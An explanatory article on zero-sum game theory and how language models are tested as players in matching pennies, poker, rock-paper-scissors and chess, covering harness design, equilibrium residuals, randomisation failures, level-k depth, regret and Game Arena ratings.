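# Zero-sum and adversarial strategic reasoning among language-model agents in games and simulated markets

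## What is a zero-sum game, and how is a language model made to play one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions, which is a number representing how good the result is for that player. Chess, auctions and price wars between two shops are all games in this sense. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the others lose. In a general-sum game, the total depends on what the players do, and they can all gain or all lose.

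Researchers now use such games to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by setting one model against another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an open platform on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where models from rival laboratories play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of lying and accusation. They built it because the best models now score close to the maximum on fixed sets of questions, some of which may have leaked into the training data, and because human and machine judges of free text are inconsistent. A game has a winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. But beating a weak opponent shows little about a model's skill, so it helps to have a standard of good play that doesn't depend on the opponent.

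### Strategies, equilibrium and the value of a game

A strategy specifies an action for every situation a player might face. It can also be mixed, meaning that the player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as when a footballer gives each penalty a 60% chance of going left. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone.

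Matching pennies is about the smallest game that can illustrate these ideas. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. In this version, the row player gains 2 if both coins show heads, gains 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. The column player always gets the opposite amount, so the game is zero-sum.

| Row player's payoff | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
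|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | +2 | −1 |
| Row plays tails | −1 | +1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both players show heads, the column player wants to switch to tails. Then the row player wants tails too, then the column player wants heads, then the row player wants heads, and both show heads again.

Let row play heads with probability $p$. Against heads, row earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average. Against tails, row earns $-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$. A higher $p$ helps against heads and hurts against tails, and a good opponent will choose whichever gives row less. Row therefore does best when the two amounts are equal. Solving $3p - 1 = 1 - 2p$ gives $p = 0.4$, and row then earns an average of 0.2 per round whatever column does. The same calculation for column also gives heads with probability 0.4, which limits row to an average of 0.2 whatever row does, so the value of the game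 is 0.2.

The bonus on heads should make row play heads *less* than half the time, odd as that looks. If row tossed a fair coin, column could always play tails and hold row to zero. Row has to play tails more often to make that option worse for column.

Always playing heads is much worse, because an opponent who notices will show tails every time and row will lose 1 per round. A strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays the best response to it. The value here is 0.2, so always playing heads has an exploitability of 0.2 − (−1) = 1.2. The fair coin has an exploitability of 0.2, and the 0.4 mixture has zero.

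John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has such a value. Write $A$ for the table of row's payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ for the mixed strategies of row and column. The minimax theorem is then

$$\max_x \min_y \, x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, x^{\top} A y \;=\; v .$$

On the left, row commits to its probabilities first, and column responds with the play that is worst for row. On the right, column commits first and row responds with its best play. By the theorem, both sides equal the same number $v$. A player with the right probabilities could therefore announce them in advance without being worse off, provided that each draw stays secret. In this notation, the exploitability of $x$ is $v - \min_y x^{\top} A y$.

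The equilibrium mixture is safe, but it can earn less than another strategy would against a weak opponent. Suppose the column player is a beginner who always shows heads. The equilibrium mixture still earns row 0.2 per round, while always playing heads would earn 2. To earn the higher payoff, row needs opponent modelling, which means inferring how an opponent plays from its behaviour and adjusting to that. Any such adjustment makes row exploitable if the beginner was only pretending. Repeated play has its own measures for this kind of adaptation, such as level-k reasoning (how many rounds of "she thinks that I think" a player works through) and regret (how much more a player would have earned by using the best alternative to what it did).

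### Why the guarantee needs two players and a zero sum

In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy that most benefits one player also most harms the other. At equilibrium, an opponent cannot gain by changing its strategy, so it cannot reduce the other player's payoff that way either. This reasoning fails if there is a third player or if the total payoff can vary, because one player's gain no longer has to equal the other's loss.

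In one three-player zero-sum game, each player shows heads or tails. If all three match, no one pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two. It is an equilibrium for everyone to toss a fair coin, because no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and each player's average payoff is zero. But two players can gain by both showing heads every time. The third, still tossing a fair coin, is then the odd one out in half the rounds and loses 1 per round on average. The two players don't need to have agreed on this. A shared habit of picking heads has the same effect, which seems worth remembering when several players are copies of one model.

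In two-player general-sum games, the problem is different because both players can follow equilibrium strategies and still do badly. Suppose a man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he prefers a boxing match and she prefers the ballet. Each gets 2 if they meet at the event they prefer, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they go to different events. Meeting at the boxing is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at the ballet. If he goes to the boxing and she goes to the ballet, each has played a strategy from one of these equilibria, but both get nothing. That can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player is safe against any strategy of the other. Advice to "play the equilibrium" is therefore much less useful outside two-player zero-sum games.

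### Rival firms, and the effect of scoring by rank

Competition between businesses is usually not zero-sum, because their total profit depends on the prices they choose. Suppose two shops each choose a high or a low price. If both prices are high, each shop earns 2, for a total of 4. If both are low, each earns 1, for a total of 2. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns 3 and its rival earns 0, for a total of 3. Each shop earns more by choosing the low price, whatever the other does, yet both earn more when both prices are high than when both are low. Shops that compete repeatedly therefore have a reason to look for a way to keep both prices high. Economists call it collusion when sellers who should be competing keep prices away from the competitive level. Collusion is explicit if the sellers agree on it and tacit if they do not communicate. Pricing experiments use a fuller model of customer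 demand, but the sellers face the same conflict.

If each shop is instead paid the difference between its profit and its rival's, the game becomes zero-sum. Both shops get 0 when they both set high prices or both set low prices, so they no longer have a reason to collude. If one undercuts the other, it gets +3 and its rival gets −3. The new payoff also gives a shop a reason to harm its rival at its own expense. A move that costs the shop 1 and its rival 2 would be a loss if the shop kept its own profit, but now it raises the shop's payoff by 1.

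Scoring by rank alone goes further. If finishing first is worth +1 and finishing second is worth −1, the margin doesn't matter. A shop that is slightly behind near the end should take a gamble that could put it ahead, even if the gamble loses money on average, because a large defeat scores the same −1 as a narrow one. With three or more shops, scoring by rank does not restore the two-player guarantee, because two shops can still act together against a third.

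Leaderboards can score a game as zero-sum even when its own payoffs are not. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends Game Arena to 39 models and ten games, seven of them plainly zero-sum. Bargaining is not zero-sum. Two players divide books, hats and basketballs, each with a secret valuation of the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. To put bargaining on the same scale as games like chess, the paper reduces every negotiation to a win, a draw or a loss. A deal worth 6 to one player and 7 to the other then presumably counts as a loss for the player with 6, who would have drawn by refusing every offer. In Coin Game, another of the ten, two teams collect coins on separate boards and neither can interfere with the other's, so only the comparison of their final scores is zero-sum.

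Whether any of this changes how a model plays depends on its instructions. If a model is prompted to get a good deal, but its rating rises only when it does better than its partner, it is playing one game and being scored on another. Similarly, "Maximise your profit" and "finish ahead of your rival" define two different games in the same market.

### What the players can see

Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole position and every move that led to it. In a game of imperfect information, players cannot see something that matters, such as an opponent's cards. Matching pennies is also a game of imperfect information, because each player chooses without seeing the other's coin.

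In a game of perfect information, players don't need to randomise, because every position has a move that is best even if the opponent knows it is coming. Mathematicians have worked out the result of flawless play for a few such games, though not for chess. Plomecka and colleagues list checkers as a draw and Four in a Row, their version of Connect Four, as a forced win for the player who starts.

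In a game with hidden information, predictable play reveals what a player is hiding. A poker player who bets only with strong cards shows opponents when to fold, so the player must also bet with some weak hands. The right number of these bluffs depends on how the player handles strong hands, so a move can't be judged by itself. A single rule is enough to add hidden information to a game. In Dark Hex, another game in the Game Arena suite, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, but neither can see an opponent's stone until they try to play on the same cell.

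### One turn of a language-model agent

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so a program called a harness connects it to the game. The harness describes the game to the model, passes the model's moves to the game and handles invalid answers.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe how a model chooses Black's move in a late chess endgame on Game Arena. The harness sends the model a single message containing the current position as a compact line of letters and digits, the full list of moves so far, the colour the model is playing, and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with the words "Final Answer" and one move in standard chess notation. The model writes out its reasoning and its move. The harness extracts the move, and the game engine checks that it is legal and updates the board. The opponent then gets a message in the same form, which includes the move but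 not the reasoning behind it. The researchers keep the reasoning for analysis.

The message gives the position in two forms because some earlier models struggled to read the compact line but handled the list of moves well. It includes an instruction to play the strongest move because a model might otherwise reasonably aim for a friendly or entertaining game. It leaves out the rules of chess, which appear many times in any current model's training data. The rules of an unfamiliar game would have to be included.

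If the move is illegal, the harness reports only that it was not legal and prompts the model for another, without explaining why or listing alternatives. The model gets three retries and loses the game if the last one also fails. In poker, the model gets one retry. If that fails, the harness checks on the model's behalf, or folds if the model is facing a bet. In Werewolf, a model that keeps producing unreadable answers forfeits its turn.

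The harness in *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025), built on DeepMind's OpenSpiel library of games, normally lists the legal moves for the model. The paper's sample prompt comes from Kuhn poker, a miniature poker with three cards. It gives the model its card (a jack), the betting so far, the size of the pot and two numbered actions, check and bet. The reply must have a field for the reasoning followed by a field for the number of the action. The reasoning deliberately comes first, because otherwise it could merely justify an action already chosen. Listing the legal actions removes most of the need to keep track of the game's state. Game Arena withholds them in chess, so a model can lose because it failed to track a bishop's position, and the result will look the same as a loss from bad planning.

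The harness also supplies the model's memory. The model's parameters do not change between moves, so its only record of earlier play is the text that the harness sends again. In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divide play into episodes of 100 hands. Within an episode, the model receives the complete record of earlier hands, including both players' cards even when a hand ended without a showdown, which makes opponent modelling much faster than at a real card table. Each new episode starts without that record. In Werewolf, each player's log contains only the events that its role allows it to know about, so the werewolves' night-time votes do not appear in the villagers' logs. When a log becomes too long for the model to take in, the harness drops the oldest quarter.

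The poker prompt, whose designers consulted professional players, includes strategic advice as well as a description of the game. It sets the aim of maximising expected winnings, recommends equilibrium play by default, and advises departing from it when the opponent shows a habit worth exploiting. The experiment therefore measures how a model plays with this advice. That is a defensible choice, but a model without the advice might play quite differently.

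Plomecka and colleagues have some evidence of how much the harness can matter, because they re-entered eight models under an updated harness partway through. All eight gained between 21 and 101 points on the rating scale explained below, while the ratings of fifteen unchanged entries moved by between −27 and +19. New opponents had joined in the meantime, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points with the same underlying model, which is more than the gap between many neighbours on the leaderboard.

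### Measuring strength against other models

The usual approach is to let models play each other and summarise the results as an Elo rating, a score for playing strength in which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings of players $i$ and $j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}} .$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Both Game Arena papers fit the ratings to all results at once and count a draw as half a win.

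The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Per-game tables usually set it at the weakest model, so ratings from separate lists can't be compared. GPT-5.2 has a chess rating of 933 in the list by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues and 831 in the later list, but this doesn't show that the model got worse, because the first list sets DeepSeek V3.2 at zero and the later one sets Claude Sonnet 4.5 at zero.

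A deeper problem is that the formula assumes players can be ranked on a single scale of strength. Imagine three rock-paper-scissors players, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest in every pairing even though each result is certain. Plomecka and colleagues' rating has a milder version of this problem because it combines ten games. In their first release, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243, which predicts a nearly even contest. Head to head, Opus 5 won 54, drew 1 and lost 13 across four board games, but lost all eight games of chess and lost at poker by 82 to 118. Gemini 4 Carbon leads their combined table of 39 models but comes last in Dots and Boxes.

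Ratings also depend on which opponents are in the pool. If the column players in matching pennies favor heads, a row player who always shows heads would rank first despite an exploitability of 1.2, because no opponent in that pool exploits the strategy.

In team games with unequal roles, results also depend on the luck of which role a player draws. When one model played all eight seats of Werewolf under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of the games, so a player who often drew the villager role would have looked stronger than it was. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules until the villagers' win rate fell to 57%, and they rate each model separately in each role.

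### Measuring strength against a fixed or solved opponent

An alternative is to test every model against the same opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do this in chess with Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, set to several weaker levels of known rating. This places the models on an outside scale that doesn't shift when the pool of models changes, though the researchers warn that it becomes less reliable beyond the range of levels used. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues include an opponent that picks legal moves at random. A model's result against this opponent is informative mainly when the model fails to win.

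In solved games, researchers can also compare a model's play with perfect play. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues propose measuring the share of moves that match the optimal or equilibrium policy. This works well in Four in a Row, where each move either preserves the best achievable result or loses it. It can be badly misleading in games where the equilibrium requires players to randomize. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is to play heads and tails equally often, so a player who shows heads a thousand times in a row matches it on every move, even though the overall frequencies are wrong.

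Playing against an equilibrium opponent doesn't reveal a strategy's weaknesses either. If column shows heads with probability 0.4, row earns 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 with heads and 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 with tails, so every row strategy earns exactly 0.2, the value of the game. This opponent doesn't exploit row's mistakes, so a strategy can score respectably against it and still be easy for another opponent to exploit.

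Measuring exploitability would reveal this, but it requires knowing the model's action probabilities in every situation the game can produce and computing a best response to them. For matching pennies, that means asking the model the same question a few hundred times. For full-scale poker, brute force is infeasible. Plomecka and colleagues put the model fees for their poker matches at about $1.04 million, and those matches covered only a tiny fraction of the situations that can arise. In large games, researchers mostly have to rely on results against the opponents they have.

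## Can language models randomise, and do they anticipate a rival's choice?

To play matching pennies well, a player has to work out the equilibrium mixture, choose at random in those proportions, and notice when an opponent does not. A model can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Researchers can test each ability separately in matrix games, where one player picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column, because these games are small enough to solve exactly.

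### Working out the mixture

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models unlabelled payoff tables for two-player zero-sum games and asked for a mixed strategy for each player. Nobody played the games. The score is the equilibrium residual, which measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. If $A$ is the table of row's payoffs and $p$ and $q$ are the strategies of row and column, then

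$$\text{residual} = \Big[\max_i (Aq)_i - p^{\top}Aq\Big] + \Big[p^{\top}Aq - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j\Big].$$

The first bracket is what the row player would gain by switching to its best response, and the second is the same gain for the column player. The residual is therefore the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities and is zero only at equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divide it by twice the range of payoffs in the table and count an answer as a success if the result is below 0.10.

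This threshold is fairly generous. In the matching pennies game from the previous section, both players should show heads with probability 0.4. If a model answers that both should toss a fair coin, row could earn 0.5 by always playing heads, and column could hold row to 0 by always playing tails, so the residual is 0.5. The payoffs run from −1 to 2, so the divisor is 6 and the score is 0.083, which counts as a success.

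Most of the experiments use Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The table gives its success rates, in per cent, before and after training on 2×2 and 3×3 games. Except where noted, the model had four attempts at each game and only the best one counted.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Simple rule: pick the action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
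| Trained on a solver's answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| The same, first attempt only | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Trained on the residual | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

Nie and colleagues describe three regimes. In the first, which they call semantic lookup, the model seems to recall solutions to famous games. Before training, it solves textbook games perfectly when given their names, but on anonymous tables it does worse than a rule that never mixes. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut its success on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%.

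After training, the model shows what the paper calls learned approximate computation. It succeeds on tables larger than any in its training data, and the quality of its answers barely changes when the researchers reorder the rows or rescale the payoffs. Some models learned to copy a solver's equilibrium. Others saw no solutions and received a higher reward for a lower residual. The second method gave inconsistent results, succeeding on 58%, 40% and 14% of 5×5 games in three training runs.

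On 8×8 games with payoffs drawn from a bell curve instead of the whole numbers used in training, the solver-trained models averaged 49% and the residual-trained models 36%. There was a theoretical reason to expect the residual to do better on unfamiliar payoffs, since a tiny change in a table can make a solver jump to a completely different equilibrium, whereas the residual of a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most twice the largest change in any entry.

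Both kinds of model collapse when games reach about 12×12, which the paper calls output-interface failure. Prompt length can't fully explain this, because the success rate was still 83% on 3×3 games padded with irrelevant text to the length of a 12×12 prompt. In a better control, the researchers expanded 3×3 games to 12×12 by adding rows and columns that no sensible player would use. The solver-trained models succeeded on 95% of these, compared with 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. When the researchers instead surrounded the same 3×3 blocks with random numbers, which changes the equilibrium, success fell to 6%.

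"Output-interface failure" seems too narrow a name, because the model also failed to find good strategies. After training with written working, it produced correctly formatted answers to 93% of 12×12 problems but succeeded on only 4%. Nie and colleagues attribute the collapse to both strategic difficulty and formatting, and they caution against generalising from one small model. Larger models from 2026 can solve at least a 2×2 game in their written reasoning, so researchers can check whether they then play the solution.

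### From stating a mixture to playing it

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) ran the simplest version of this check, with no opponent and no prizes. Foster asked each model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 2/3, and otherwise choose another letter, and repeated the request in fresh conversations. The study covered three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight ones (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). None is its developer's strongest commercial model.

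With reasoning on, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more probable letter when the probabilities were unequal, Gemma and Qwen over 3,840 replies each. Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Telling a model to choose a letter two thirds of the time therefore had almost the same effect as telling it to choose that letter always. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 percentage points, when it answered immediately, to 18.4.

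Foster then let the models see their earlier choices over ten decisions. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models came close to 50%, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, compared with about 12 expected from a fair coin. An opponent who counted Gemma's first nine choices could have predicted the tenth with certainty.

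With a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, the models' average errors fell to between 1 and 3 points, about what perfect randomisation would produce in samples of this size. The models could turn a probability into a procedure and lacked only a source of randomness.

A language model generates text by drawing each word at random from a probability distribution, but that distribution may not match the one it is told to use. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this, mainly in GPT-4o, a much older model. When told to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o output A in all 200 calls, although it correctly gave the 70/30 split when asked to describe the distribution. This happens because the model puts almost all the probability on one answer before the random draw. Users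 can flatten the distribution by raising the temperature setting, but on some tasks a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

Training a model to follow instructions appears to make it worse at randomising. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between requested and actual frequencies at each stage of training of OLMo-2, an open model, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible gap). The gap rose from 0.24 in the original text-prediction model to 0.44 at the end of training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared sequences of ten supposedly random integers from Llama 3.1 before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Before that training, the number of repeated integers was much closer to that in genuinely random sequences.

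Foster also had the six models play a version of matching pennies. The table gives the payoffs to the row and column players in multiples of a base prize, with $k$ set to 2, 4 or 8.

| Row's payoff, column's payoff | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The game is strictly zero-sum only when $k = 2$, because the total payoff varies in the other versions. In every version, though, the row player wants to match and the column player wants to avoid a match. Raising $k$ changes only row's payoffs, and row's equilibrium mixture has to keep column indifferent, so row should still play top half the time. Column should play left with probability $1/k$.

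With $k = 8$ and reasoning on, all six models played top in at least 95% of replies. Goeree and Holt found a similar rate among people, 96%, in the 2001 experiment that Foster adapted. A column player who expects top can earn 2 by always playing right, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium.

Foster read a random sample of replies, and all 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku (as column player) computed the correct mixture, then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose top. So a model's ability to state the right mixture is poor evidence that it will play that mixture.

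These replies can reasonably be defended, because the prompt describes a one-time choice and includes no instruction to randomise. Picking a single action does no harm against an opponent at equilibrium, and becomes a disadvantage only if the opponent can predict it. But an opponent could predict it by putting the same question to its own copy of the model. The defence also doesn't apply to the letter-choosing task, where the prompt included an instruction to use specific probabilities.

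Access to random numbers helped less in the game, because using them was optional. Gemma drew a random number in 98% of decisions when $k = 2$, but in only 7% when the prizes were unequal and predictable play was most tempting. Haiku almost always used the tool, and Luna usually did. An opponent who had studied their choices could not earn significantly more than the equilibrium payoff against either model, but could earn an estimated 4% to 14% more against the other four.

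### Falling into patterns and exploiting them

Over many rounds, a model can have the right overall frequencies and still be predictable. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families play 50 rounds of matching pennies, with a prompt stating that the equilibrium is 50/50. Without written reasoning, the three larger models matched those frequencies almost exactly, mostly by alternating between the two moves. In some runs without random sampling, one player won every round even though both had perfect 50/50 frequencies. If both players alternate in step, the loser could reverse the result by playing one move twice in a row and then alternating again.

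The same models did much worse on 48 randomly generated games without familiar names. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of them, and Llama-3-70B did so in none. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that an untrained model depends on recognising the game.

Newer models are much better at exploiting patterns in an opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. Some programs follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Others use patterns in the opponent's moves to predict the next one and try to beat it. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. These payoffs are not strictly zero-sum, but the equilibrium is still to play each move a third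 of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule bots. Their advantage came mainly from finding the pattern sooner, since people eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open-weight model, won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use the growing record. Neither the models nor people beat the most complex fixed-rule bot much more often than chance. Win rates were also mostly lower against the adaptive bots.

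Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's choices. The program for people tracks how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for the two Gemini models use a larger table that tracks how often each move follows another, and the program for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger one. Tracking pairs of moves helps against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, because the player can learn that paper follows rock. Counting single moves doesn't help, because the bot plays each one a third of the time. The programs are only hypotheses about how the players decide, since a program can predict a player's choices without using the same process.

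This is a large improvement on earlier models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of shorter games in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. The comparison is probably a little unfair to people, because models can reread the record of earlier rounds, which people have to remember. The comparison is also weak evidence of how exploitable the models are.

A model's written reasoning about its opponent is weaker evidence that it anticipates the opponent's choices than its win rate is. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues sorted Llama 3 70B's explanations by type and found that the model mostly discussed its opponent in matching pennies but relied on fixed rules in rock-paper-scissors, although the two games call for much the same thinking.

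### How many steps of "she thinks that I think"?

In a first meeting, a player has no past moves to learn from and has to predict the opponent's reasoning. The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is nearest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, so a crowd of them averages about 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and further steps lead to 15, 10 and so on towards 0, which is what everyone picks at equilibrium.

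Yet 0 is usually a bad guess. If half the players pick 33 and half pick 22, the average is 27.5 and the target is about 18. To win, a player needs to think one step further than the others, and one who reasons all the way to equilibrium guesses too low.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured models' level of reasoning in several games. Models trained to reason before answering often reasoned more deeply than people had in earlier experiments, and GPT-o1 generally did best. Standard models consistently reasoned less deeply than people. With enough feedback, the models also learned to reason more deeply. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that some models reason more deeply than others, and that depth increases with scale. But it found that an agent keeps the same level throughout a repeated game, which is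 hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's finding on learning.

The rock-paper-scissors results suggest that a player can improve by predicting its opponent better, without reasoning at a higher level. All of Wang and colleagues' programs are level-1, because they predict the opponent from its past moves and ignore the possibility that the opponent is predicting theirs. A level-1 player can get much better at prediction and still lose to a rival that anticipates its next move.

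Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated depth for 22 models in 13 matrix games. Their method treats a model's repeated choices as if they came from a population of players at different levels. The share of players at level $k$ is

$$f_k = \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average level. A level-$k$ player believes that its opponents are a mixture of lower levels and works out the expected payoff $U_i^{(k)}$ of each action $i$. It then chooses action $i$ with probability

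$$P^{(k)}(i) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\gamma k\, U_i^{(k)}\big)}{\sum_a \exp\!\big(\gamma k\, U_a^{(k)}\big)} .$$

A level-0 player chooses completely at random, and higher-level players pick the best-looking action more reliably. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how sharply choices respond to payoffs, which lets the method distinguish shallow reasoning from noisy choice. The researchers ran each model 30 times on each game and found the values of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ that made its choices most likely.

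In the basic competitive game, GPT-o1 had an estimated strategic depth of 4.74, GPT-4o 1.54 and DeepSeek-R1 0.08. But in one of the cooperative games, DeepSeek-R1 reached 4.23 and GPT-o1 0.63, so a single number would not describe either model's strategic depth well. Six models scored higher than people in the one game with human data. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. In the competitive game, it raised Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered GPT-4o from 1.54 to 0.51, according to *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, an earlier version of the paper.

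A high $\tau$ does not mean that a model is hard to beat. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-o1 consistently picked the action with the best worst case. In the competitive game they print, where GPT-o1 has the highest $\tau$, two of the row player's three actions tie under this rule, each with a worst payoff of −5. An opponent who expects the rule can play the third column and inflict −5 every time. Mixing the first two rows about 55 to 45 would instead guarantee the row player an average of about +0.9. (The printed game is not quite zero-sum, since the payoffs fail to cancel in four of its nine cells.)

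### Regret over many rounds

If row plays actions $i_1, \dots, i_T$ over $T$ rounds and column plays $j_1, \dots, j_T$, row's regret is

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{i j_t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{i_t j_t} .$$

A player's regret after $T$ rounds, $R_T$, is the total payoff the best single action would have earned in hindsight minus the total payoff the player actually received. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and an opponent plays rock 60 times, paper 20 times and scissors 20 times. Always playing paper would have scored 60 − 20 = 40, so a player who scored 10 has a regret of 30. A player has low regret in the long run if $R_T/T$ shrinks towards zero.

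In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret on both sides brings average play near equilibrium. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the frequencies with which row and column used their actions, and let $u$ be row's average payoff. Row's regret per round is $\max_i (A\bar{y})_i - u$. Column's average payoff is $-u$, so its regret per round is $u - \min_j (\bar{x}^{\top}A)_j$. When we add the two, $u$ cancels and leaves

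$$\max_i (A\bar{y})_i - \min_j (\bar{x}^{\top}A)_j ,$$

which is Nie and colleagues' residual before they rescale it. If each player's regret is at most 0.01 per round, the residual is at most 0.02, and neither player's frequencies are easy to exploit.

The converse is false, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' alternating players illustrate. With stakes of 1 per round, the player who lost all 50 rounds had a regret of 50, because always showing heads would have broken even. The winner had a regret of −50, because it won 50 more than any fixed action would have. The two regrets add up to zero, which is why the frequencies looked perfect.

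A player can also have low regret and still miss chances to win. Against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, playing the same move every round breaks even. A player who chooses at random therefore has almost no regret, even though spotting the cycle would let them win every round.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) applied this measure to an earlier generation of models, in repeated games and in online learning, where a single player faces payoffs that change from round to round. It tested whether regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. In some cases regret instead grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so the player's average regret per round did not shrink toward zero. The paper also argued on theoretical grounds that models can inherit about the same regret as the people who produced their training data, and proposed training models directly to reduce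 regret.

Nie and colleagues later tried a related idea, rewarding low regret in single games, and got the erratic results described above. Wang and colleagues' win rates give indirect evidence about adaptation over time. The early success of GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models is consistent with low regret against a predictable opponent. GPT OSS 120B's decline over 300 rounds suggests that more experience does not always help.

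## How well do they plan in chess and other games where the whole board is visible?

The difficulty in chess is working out where a move leads, since neither player needs to randomise or guess what the other is hiding. One way to do this is to search, by imagining a move, the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. Another is to use pattern knowledge, judging from experience whether a position is good or bad without looking ahead. A chess engine such as Stockfish searches millions of positions per second, but a language model can search far fewer because it has to do most of its searching in the text it writes before moving.

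When Game Arena opened with chess in August 2025, models played badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that they were doing "not very well atm" at games, in a post reproduced in the Chess.com article *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, as Chessdom reported.

### Chess ratings on Game Arena

The Game Arena technical report, published in September 2026, covers eleven models available that February. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 40 games, 20 with each colour. The harness did not list the legal moves, and a model lost the game if it repeatedly made illegal ones. The table gives the ratings from these games and from a second set in which every game began with one of 20 popular openings.

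| Model | Normal start | Set openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

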